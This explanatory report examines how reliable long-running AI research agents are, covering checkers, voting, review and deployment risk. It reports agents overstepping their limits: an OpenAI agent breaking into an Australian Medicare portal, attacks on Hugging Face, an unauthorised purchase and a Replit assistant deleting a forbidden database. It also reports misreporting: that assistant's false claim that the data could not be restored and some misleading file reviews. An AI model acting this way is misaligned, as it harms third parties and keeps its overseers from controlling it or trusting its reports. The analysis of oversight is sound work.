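Newer versions improved on both measures.

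| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |

From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the error rate on a single try fell by about a third, and the share of families with at least one error fell by more than half. The margins of error overlap slightly, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Still, these results are better evidence that reliability rises with capability than that it lags behind.

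The test is a poor measure of how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly without a calculator or other tools, but nobody tested them on 16 tries. The models also had no tools and answered in a single turn, and 73% of their wrong answers came from misreading images. More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A research agent that has to read charts would share this weakness, but one that works mostly with code and tables might not.

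### How 10,000 agents solved a famous problem

In September 2026, AI agents solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

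The agents ran on an internal model much stronger than GPT-6 Astra and worked in groups whose members could message each other. OpenAI set them to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous math questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and on a few other problems. For the Navier–Stokes problem, it told some groups to prove that fluids always flow smoothly and others to prove that they don't. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups.

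The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The agents had produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem alone. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

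This was a success in the pass@k sense, where one good result is enough, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how often an agent's argument was right. Most of those 130 billion tokens may have gone into ideas that failed, which would not make the proof any less correct. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, anyone can run the Lean check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. Readers don't have to trust the agents either, but they do need to confirm that the formal statement matches the official problem.

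People also made several decisions that the agents would have had to make themselves on an open research question. The problem was already stated precisely, and OpenAI chose which versions to try, when to abandon the other problems and which ideas to share.

### What a perfect checker is worth

Suppose agents make 10,000 separate attempts at a problem and one in a thousand is right. (This is a simplification, because the Navier–Stokes agents worked together.) A perfect checker rejects the 9,990 wrong attempts and leaves the 10 right ones. The table shows the results for worse checkers.

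| Checker | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Chance that an accepted result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Accepts 1% of wrong results | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Accepts 22% of wrong results and rejects 30% of right ones | 7 | 2,198 | 0.3% |

The last row uses the error rates of the LLM judge to which Luo and colleagues gave papers, logs and code. With a judge like that, more attempts don't help, because they produce more right and wrong results in the same proportion. If the checker were perfect, extra attempts could only help, and even a very unreliable agent would be useful if it were cheap to run and occasionally right.

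In the Navier–Stokes project, the agents began translating their proof into Lean only after they had found it, so they could not use Lean to sort good ideas from bad ones during those 88 hours. However, an agent can test most steps of a proof by reading it closely or running a calculation, without waiting for new data. A mistake it misses will make the later translation into Lean fail.

Most empirical research has nothing like this. To check whether the statistics office's new method works for rich people who refuse to answer, someone would need to know their true incomes, perhaps from tax records. The TabPFN agent's claim that no signal inside the model could work is even harder to check, because no number of failed attempts would prove it. Experts can judge such claims, but at a day per report, one expert would need about 40 working years to read 10,000 reports.

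This argument also explains why a lab can announce a famous theorem around the same time that its models fail to write an acceptable paper. In mathematics, the lab can publish the one attempt that worked, but a person who commissions an investigation gets a single report and has to decide whether to believe it.

### A measurable goal that the agents still missed

Epoch AI's training-method task looks like a counterexample, because the agents could measure their progress but none matched SDPO, the method people had found.

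The score was a much worse checker than Lean, though, because the agents could raise it just by repeating runs. Each score also took a lot of time and compute. If a run took 10 GPU hours (an invented figure), the 3,000-hour budget would allow 300 attempts. A low score could mean either that the idea was bad or that the agent had implemented it badly, whereas Lean reports the line where a proof fails.

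A checker can make up for an unreliable agent only if it is easy to run, accurate and hard to fool, so a measurable goal alone is not enough. On this reading, Epoch's result fits the argument.

Claude Fable 5 still fell short when it had the SDPO paper and no longer needed to search for an idea. This part of the result looks like a lack of practical skill, which better checking would not have fixed.

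The two cases also differ in ways unrelated to checking, since OpenAI used a stronger model, thousands of agents and far more money. A fairer test would give the same model and budget to two versions of one task, one scored instantly and exactly, the other slowly and noisily. If the agents did equally badly on both, ease of checking would be a poor explanation for the difference between mathematics and open research.

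### A growing chasm or growing automation?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They apply this to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own progress by automating AI research. Most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks with easily verifiable results. They think these tests leave out much of what researchers do. They plan to repeat their open-ended evaluations regularly with better models and scaffolds.

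There is good evidence of a gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks, but only weak evidence that it is growing. A trend requires at least two measurements, and the rejected papers on personas and TabPFN came from a single round of tests. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly even though no program marks the work, which is evidence against a growing gap. That evidence is only partial, because freelance clients specify what to deliver, which is not the case in open-ended research. The two kinds of task also have no common scale, so once agents score nearly 100% on a verifiable benchmark, the gap in percentage points can only shrink, even if agents keep improving at verifiable tasks and go on to prove famous theorems.

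The laboratories are more optimistic about their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Their success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty.

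The agents' success rates are better evidence of reliability than the hours they work, which show only how much OpenAI uses them. But the rates cover only tasks whose outcomes OpenAI could determine. This probably favours verifiable work, so the rates could rise even if agents made no progress on open questions. Over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours also needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

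*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI without help. An average success rate would hide differences between types of task. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

Some accounts of automated research also turn out to overstate what the model did. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a short and rather vague prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* later added a clarification from Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training and that Sol had to adapt and run it. Liu thought this had still saved two senior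 researchers perhaps two weeks. In its July system card, OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That percentage is hard to interpret because a few decisions, such as which question to study, can matter more than hundreds of choices about settings. Anthropic also said that full recursive self-improvement had not yet happened.

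The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Agents can take over a growing share of well-defined research tasks while people still decide what is worth doing and whether to believe the results. The positions differ mainly on how soon agents will be able to make those decisions too.

Kapoor and colleagues would have to withdraw their claim of a chasm if, over several rounds of their tests, the original researchers accepted agents' papers about as often as papers by human scientists who had the same question, budget and time. A single acceptance would not be enough, for the same reasons that one conference acceptance is weak evidence.

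The laboratories' forecast would look doubtful if better models needed no less human help than earlier ones on tasks of the same length. OpenAI could also have independent researchers grade a random sample of the tasks it excluded because the outcome was uncertain. If success on those tasks did not improve while the published rate kept rising, the reported progress would be limited to work that is easy to check.

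## What makes long investigations more reliable?

Few research questions have a checker as good as Lean, but a person or program can still check many parts of an investigation. These checks work best on misreported numbers and on mistakes in small, well-defined steps. They help less with overconfidence, and very little with poor judgement about what to investigate.

### Tracing each number to its source

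A simple search of the agent's files misses most misattributed numbers, because the numbers do appear in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label it in the files. The checker uses no language model, so it always gives the same result for the same paper.

The checker takes each number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It collects the words near it, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. It then searches the agent's result files and logs, but not its code or notes, for values that round to the reported number. Each match gets a score:

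score = shared words / √(words in either place × words around the number in the paper)

Suppose the paper has nine relevant words around the number. A four-word label that shares three of them scores 3/√(10 × 9), or 0.32. If it shares only one, it scores 1/√(12 × 9), or 0.10, which is below the checker's threshold of 0.12. In a real case, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the agent's files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

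A high score can still be a coincidence, especially if a file holds hundreds of similar results with similar labels. The checker tests for this with decoys, ten false numbers close to the reported one. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker searches for each decoy as if it had appeared in the same sentence, and certifies the reported number only if it outscores every decoy. In a set of deliberately wrong numbers, this test reduced the share that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. The decoys mainly protect against invented numbers. They did not improve precision on the numbers that people had labelled, and they made the checker miss more good ones.

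The checker certified 85 of the 211 results that annotators had labelled, and 78 of those 85 (92%) came from the stated source. The sample deliberately included many certified results. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the checker certifies only 23% of all results.

An uncertified number may still be true. Annotators traced 80 of the 126 uncertified results (63%) to the right source. Some of these went uncertified because an unrelated log line scored higher than the right entry, and others because the sentence reported several numbers at once, which weakened the match between its words and the label.

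Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the annotators had seen.

| Method | Correctly sourced results accepted | Unsupported results accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number alone | 100% | 94% |
| Checker | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |

The two methods work well together. In a test on results that the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52 results, of which 51 were correctly sourced. The checker could run first, a model could sort the results it did not certify, and a person could review the doubtful ones. The checker takes few resources to run, but it could not process 33 of the 135 papers, mostly because the agents' files were too large. It also cannot detect whether an experiment was sound. In the statistics office example, it could certify the 3% gain even though the agent had tuned only one of the two methods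 it was comparing.

### Grading the same papers with a second model

The integrity verdicts in *Into the Unknown* came from one judge, GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and checklists. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity, compared with six for GPT-6 Astra. It passed seven papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

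Each judge repeated its own verdict on more than 90% of checklist items when it graded a paper again. Grading each paper four times with one model, as the benchmark did, therefore reduces random variation but can't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight agents last. Compared with the other judge, Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient on Anthropic's agents. Either judge could have favoured its own company's models, but the difference between companies was not statistically significant. The judges also ran on different scaffolds, and no human resolved their disagreements, so it is unclear which was more accurate.

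A single judge's pass rate is a reasonable way to compare agents but a poor estimate of how many papers are trustworthy. Even the comparison can mislead if the judge checks only a few numbers. As a judge, GPT-6 Astra applied about 2.4 items per paper on where numbers came from. It rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers highly, but the checker could certify only 14% of the results in them, compared with 63% of those in GPT-5.6 Sol's papers.

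### Having other agents check the work

An early mistake may shape days of work before the report is written. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly answering research questions on the web. A language model read the record of each run and marked where the mistake began. The median was 18% of the way through the run.

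In 72% of the runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the mistake. Going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough to recover in only 35 runs. In 56, the mistake was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after going back.

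Wang and colleagues conclude that an independent judge reading the ignored evidence could have caught most of these mistakes. They based this on a language model's assessment of old logs, though, and did not rerun the tasks with such a judge.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team on six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. Every arrangement had the same computing budget.

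| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Separate agents, with outputs joined but not compared | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Lead agent checks the others | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Agents debate as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Lead agent plus debate | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Teams of agents that checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, but they completed about as many tasks as a single agent and took roughly four to six times as many turns. One likely reason they didn't complete more is that the budget was fixed, so every message between agents left less of it for the tasks.

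The averages combine tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, where agents could research filings and news separately, a team with a lead agent raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a planning game where each move depended on the last, the same arrangement cut success from 56.8% to 28.2%. Teams also tended to help little or reduce success on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Long investigations include both separable and sequential work, so a team may help with the literature search but hinder a series of experiments that build on one another.

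The paper meas​ures error amplification in two ways. The first counts extra work in the logs rather than wrong answers, and by that measure separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a lead agent. The second counts failed tasks, and by that measure amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The models are now old and the tasks were short, so the study is weak evidence about runs that last for days.

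### Voting on small steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how well cross-checking can work under the right conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. With cross-checking, a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, made every move correctly.

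The researchers called the model separately for each move and gave it only the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position. They repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other. They also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were often signs of confusion.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong answers are the same. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

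p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The table shows the effect when the model gets one answer in a thousand wrong.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Almost zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

A lead of three requires at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. But the required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. At the same error rate, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four.

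The steps must be short because voting depends on getting identical answers. If an agent made 500 decisions in each call and got 1% of them wrong, fewer than one call in a hundred would be free of errors, and identical answers would be rare. Two research reports never match word for word, so voting on them would require judging whether their conclusions were equivalent, and that judgment could be wrong.

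Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any particular wrong one. If the model is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a lead of three votes and less than 2% with a lead of ten, so more votes make the result worse. GPT-4.1 mini met the requirement. When the researchers had it try 10,000 of the moves twice, it got none of them wrong both times.

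*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a puzzle that does not meet the condition. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two blocks of pieces along a row. OpenAI's o4-mini had almost no trouble with most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. When it made each move in isolation, it failed beyond 11 pieces a side, although 12 a side takes only 168 moves. Adding votes did not solve the problem.

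Their remedy, LEAD, samples the model's next move several times. If the answers disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, and LEAD counts votes from those plans. Looking ahead can expose a wrong move that leads to a contradiction later. LEAD extended o4-mini's range to 13 pieces a side, or 195 moves. However, if every first answer is the same wrong move, LEAD accepts it without looking ahead.

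In both studies, the researchers supplied the strategy and the model only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues leave steps that require new ideas to future work.

### When the voters share their mistakes

Different models often fail on the same questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models on determining how the events in prediction markets turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the actual figure was 82.9%. The models tended to fail together when the evidence they had retrieved was incomplete or misleading.

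Voting can be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A formula in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows how much shared errors reduce the value of extra voters. If the correlation between any two voters is ρ, then N voters are worth only

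N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 15 voters are worth 1.9, and no number of them is worth more than 2. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares such a group to an echo chamber.

Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems. No vote among them could therefore be right more than 94.8% of the time. Based on the correlations between pairs, the expected rate of shared failure was only 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on just 17 problems. On a set of science questions that the models had to answer in their own words, they all failed on 12.7%.

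Voting can still select the right answer despite shared errors if the wrong answers are scattered. A correct answer with 40% of the votes will win if the other 60% are spread evenly over ten alternatives. Wrong answers are more likely to be scattered when the answer is a number than when the question is whether a method works, which has only one wrong answer.

An agent could also spend the extra budget on thinking for longer instead of voting among several answers. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two options using an invented curve in which thinking five times as long cuts the error rate from 16% to 8%. Voting among five independent answers would do better, with an error rate of about 3%. But if the five votes were all copies of a single answer half the time, voting would be wrong about 10% of the time, and thinking for longer would be the better choice.

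### Rewarding an agent for admitting doubt

If training rewards confident guesses, changing the reward is the most direct remedy for overconfidence. Under Damani and colleagues' Brier-based reward, a right answer given with confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the model's real chance of being right is p, its average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²,

which is highest when q equals p. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it says 60%, but only 0.27 if it says 90%.

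When the model reports its true confidence p, its average reward is p². The reward therefore rises with accuracy and with the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones (discrimination). A model that is right on 70 of 100 questions averages 0.49 per question if it reports 70% confidence every time, and 0.70 if it reports 100% on the right answers and 0% on the wrong ones. Training with this reward could therefore improve discrimination, which has hardly changed in recent models.

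However, to reward accurate confidence, the trainer has to know the right answers, and an open-ended question has no answer key. The trainer could still reward it in the parts of a report that someone can check, such as whether six comparisons finished.

OpenAI's training on impossible tasks avoids this problem, because the right response is always to admit failure. The GPT-5.6 models still produced misleading file reviews after this training, but nobody tested the same models without it, so those reviews don't show whether it helped. The training could make an agent give up on tasks it could have finished.

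### Keeping records and deciding what people should review

An agent is less likely to misattribute a number that it doesn't have to copy. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that a program insert each result into the report from the file where the experiment saved it. They expect this to prevent most of the misattribution they saw, but they have not tested it. The agent could still point to the wrong file, but a reader could follow the link to that file and see that the office's 12% came from a pilot on one survey.

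*Exploiting LLM Agents for Trustworthy AutoResearch in Wireless Communications* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps records throughout an investigation. A research contract fixes the meaning of the study's assumptions and quantities, so later stages can't change them unnoticed. The system saves every version of its files and shows which results depend on which. Separate validators check the intermediate work, and people can approve every stage or only selected ones.

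In the researchers' one case study, agents developed a method for determining a drone's position and orientation from communication signals. The resulting manuscript scored at least as well as related conference papers and letters. But experts guided the work throughout, so the score doesn't show how much the records helped.

Records should also show how a run ended. In 26 of 58 failed runs from one of the systems that Wang and colleagues studied, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Reporting the crash instead would take almost no effort.

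Reliable figures for how long human review takes are hard to find, but a rough calculation shows how the time depends on what people review. The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked had about 147 eligible numbers each. If a person needed five minutes to trace each number, a paper would take about 12 hours. Skipping the 23% that the checker can certify would still leave more than nine hours.

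Reviewing the plan may be a better use of that time, since mistakes tend to begin early. Suppose again that 20 of 100 investigations would fail and that each failed one takes five days to redo. Reviewing every plan for half a day takes 50 days in total. If the reviews prevent half the failures, they save 50 days of rework, which makes up for the review time even before counting the damage from false findings. If they prevent only a quarter, they save 25 days and are worthwhile only if that damage is large enough.

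The agent also has to stop at any point that needs review. Pan and colleagues recommend turning such rules into permissions the agent cannot waive. This is safer than leaving them in the prompt, where compaction may remove them.

### Choosing what to investigate

None of these remedies deals well with the poor research judgement that led experts to reject the papers on personas and TabPFN. AI reviewers and longer runs did not help much in the studies described earlier.

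In the statistics office example, the checker could trace the 3% gain to its file, and a well-trained agent could accurately estimate the chance that six comparisons had finished. Five agents might still all vote to hide incomes at random. A good record would show that the original plan was to hide them in a realistic pattern, but someone would have to understand why the change mattered. If the original plan had been to hide them at random, the record would not reveal the problem.

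Kirgis and colleagues' agents rarely gave the question to a fresh agent that had not seen the failed attempts, so it is unclear whether this would help. A fresh agent running on the same model might well have the same first ideas and give up on them just as quickly.

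## How reliable must an agent be before it acts alone where mistakes are costly?

Checks and records reduce failures in long investigations but don't eliminate them, so anyone who lets an agent act without approval has to decide how much failure to accept. That decision depends on how often the agent fails, how much damage a failure does, and whether someone would notice in time to undo the damage.

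### Why a success rate can't settle the question

Suppose a statistics office keeps a database that other departments use to set benefit payments, and it wants an agent to make 10,000 corrections a year. (The figures here are invented.) One agent gets 97% of corrections right. Its 300 failures are all formatting errors that cost $20 each to fix, or $6,000 in total. Another gets 99.5% right, but 10 of its 50 failures overwrite good data and cause wrong payments. Those 10 cost $50,000 each, or $500,000 in total, which is about 80 times the cost of all the first agent's failures.

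The harm done by real failures varies widely. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, made an unauthorised purchase, and that an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database it had been told not to touch. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $31. Replit's assistant wrongly told the database's owner that the data could not be restored.

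A better guide than the success rate is the expected harm:

expected harm = actions × serious-failure rate × share that nobody catches × cost of each failure.

The second agent has a serious-failure rate of 0.1%, so we would expect 10 serious failures in 10,000 actions. If a reviewer catches 90% of them before they take effect, an average of one a year gets through, and the expected harm is $50,000 a year. If failures are independent, there is a 37% chance that none gets through in a given year and a 26% chance that two or more do.

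The damage from a failure depends partly on how long it lasts. If wrong payments do $500 of damage a day, a mistake found after 100 days costs $50,000, and one found after two days costs $1,000. This calculation applies only to damage that stops when someone finds the mistake. Correcting the record doesn't give a family back the home it lost because a payment didn't arrive.

Expected harm can also be the same for a rare catastrophe and a frequent small loss. A one-in-a-million chance of $50 billion in damage has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $50,000, but the office could survive only the smaller loss.

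### Reviewers who trust the agent too much

An agent is an assistant if a person must approve every correction it makes. If the office drops the approval step, the agent replaces the person's checking as well as their labour, and the expected number of serious failures rises from one to ten, even though the agent is no worse than before. Having a reviewer who approves nearly everything is almost the same as having no approval step. If the reviewer catches only half of the serious failures, five get through.

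A 90% catch rate may be optimistic for this kind of work. Reviewing 10,000 corrections at two minutes each takes about 333 hours, and only one correction in a thousand contains a serious mistake. A reviewer could go weeks without finding one and reasonably conclude that the agent is safe.

Psychologists studied this problem long before language models. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a simulated flight, some with help from a computer that was usually right. Those with the computer did worse than those without it. They missed events that the computer failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

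Expertise helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Some of the drop could be because the images with wrong suggestions were harder, but it is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

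Both experiments used short, simple outputs. Readers have more reasons to trust a long report, because they may take good prose and full footnotes as signs of careful work. The Deloitte Australia report that Pan and colleagues cite for its nonexistent references and invented court quotation was 237 pages long and cost the government about A$440,000. The employment department published it in July 2025. The errors came to light when Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book that doesn't exist. In October the department published a corrected version, and Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

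Deloitte and the department had both reviewed the report and missed the errors. The department said the corrections did not affect the recommendations, so the direct damage may have been small. Still, the reader who caught the mistake happened to know the supposed author's work, and most reports won't have such a reader.

Sometimes no single part of the process is obviously at fault. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a real but outdated procedure, a language model fluently presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

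### The Medicare breach went unreported for 84 days

In June 2026, OpenAI internally tested an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. The task was to research Australia's spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

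The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the deputy prime minister calls the data "not particularly sensitive". A grader who checked only the agent's spending figures might have marked the run as a success.

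| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
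| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach |

Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, reports that OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to tell the government. No Australian agency had detected it. OpenAI found it only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face had prompted the company to search past training and test runs.

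The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems, and set up a taskforce and a review. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records for breaches by its agents. That figure covers all the incidents, and most of it probably pays for finding out what happened rather than repairing damage. Having someone read the logs in June would have cost much less.

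In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company waited to tell the government because it wanted to give a full account. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet judged both the timing and the method of the initial disclosure inadequate. It found that the gaps the incident revealed in Australia's preparedness mattered more than the immediate effects, and it expects more incidents.

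The breach also shows why a failure rate can mislead. OpenAI's search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If a billion of those runs contained 20 such breaches (an invented number), the failure rate would be one in 50 million. That rate would make the agent look extremely safe even though it probably had no reason to break into anything in most of those runs. The more useful rate is how often an agent breaks in when it can't otherwise get the data it needs, and no one has published that. Pan and colleagues make the general point that a count of incidents isn't a rate unless someone also records how often the agent had the opportunity to fail.

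### What tests can and can't rule out

An agent may pass a test without a single serious failure and still have a failure rate that is too high. If it fails with probability f on each trial, independently of the others, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − f)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below f, an evaluator needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

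n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f.

For a rate of 0.1%, n is about 3,000. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials.

Current tests are much smaller. METR runs each agent six times on each of 228 tasks, for 1,368 runs in total. If an agent passed them all and the runs were independent, METR could rule out a failure rate above about 0.2%. But runs of the same task tend to have the same result. In the worst case, the 1,368 runs are equivalent to only 228 independent trials, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1.3%. *Into the Unknown* had each agent write 15 papers. Even if all 15 were perfect, the agent could still fail 18% of the time.

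Running 3,000 trials is feasible for small actions such as correcting a record, but very expensive for long investigations. Each agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study had six days and $3,000 of model credits. At that budget, 3,000 investigations would cost up to $9 million, and an expert who graded one a day would need about 12 working years to grade them all.

Older safety fields set far stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing alone could never establish that rate, because it would require three billion hours without a catastrophe, about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead rely largely on analysis. They work out how each part can fail, test parts under extreme conditions, and add backups. If two independent systems each fail in one hour out of 32,000, both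 will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

The same argument is hard to make for agents. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of actions, and a second agent that checks its work misses 0.1% of those mistakes, the rate of uncaught mistakes would be one in a million. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together. If the second agent misses half of the first one's mistakes, the rate is one in 2,000, or 500 times higher. Agents also don't behave the same way every time, as US rules require of flight-critical software.

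The evidence also goes out of date. A certificate for an aircraft part remains useful as long as the part and its operating conditions stay the same. Pan and colleagues say that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, tools or the documents it searches change, and that any affected parts then need retesting. An office that switched models every three months would have to repeat many of its 3,000 trials each time.

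Evaluators can learn more from each trial by testing agents in situations where failure is likely, a method engineers call accelerated testing. To learn whether an agent would repeat the Medicare breach, they could give it a thousand tasks in which the data it needs is off limits. This would reveal a common failure quickly, but to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, evaluators would also need to know how often such situations arise. Accelerated testing also can't reveal failures in situations nobody thought to test.

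### Deploy with limits, or demand proof first?

Supporters of deploying agents now can argue that nobody will ever collect enough evidence in a laboratory. If the statistics office lets an agent propose 10,000 corrections and a person approves each one, it gets 10,000 trials under real conditions while limiting the damage. It can then drop the approval step for the types of correction that have gone well. Waiting also has drawbacks, because people make mistakes too and errors stay in the database until someone corrects them.

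This approach depends on good limits. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), advises organisations to set explicit limits on what agents may plan and do alone, log their actions, and be able to halt them and reverse the results. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but giving it no more authority than an untrusted computer account. After the breaches, OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and gave agents stored copies of web pages instead. It says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and called in staff.

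The main argument for demanding proof first is that limits can fail too. OpenAI knew more about its agent than any customer would, was running it in an internal test, and still took 54 days to notice the breach. Its statement about current monitoring concerns an incident it has already studied, so it is weak evidence about the next one. The people affected may also have had no say in the decision. Australian officials had to investigate a break-in by an agent they had never agreed to host, and Stone argues that governments should not be left to clean up afterwards.

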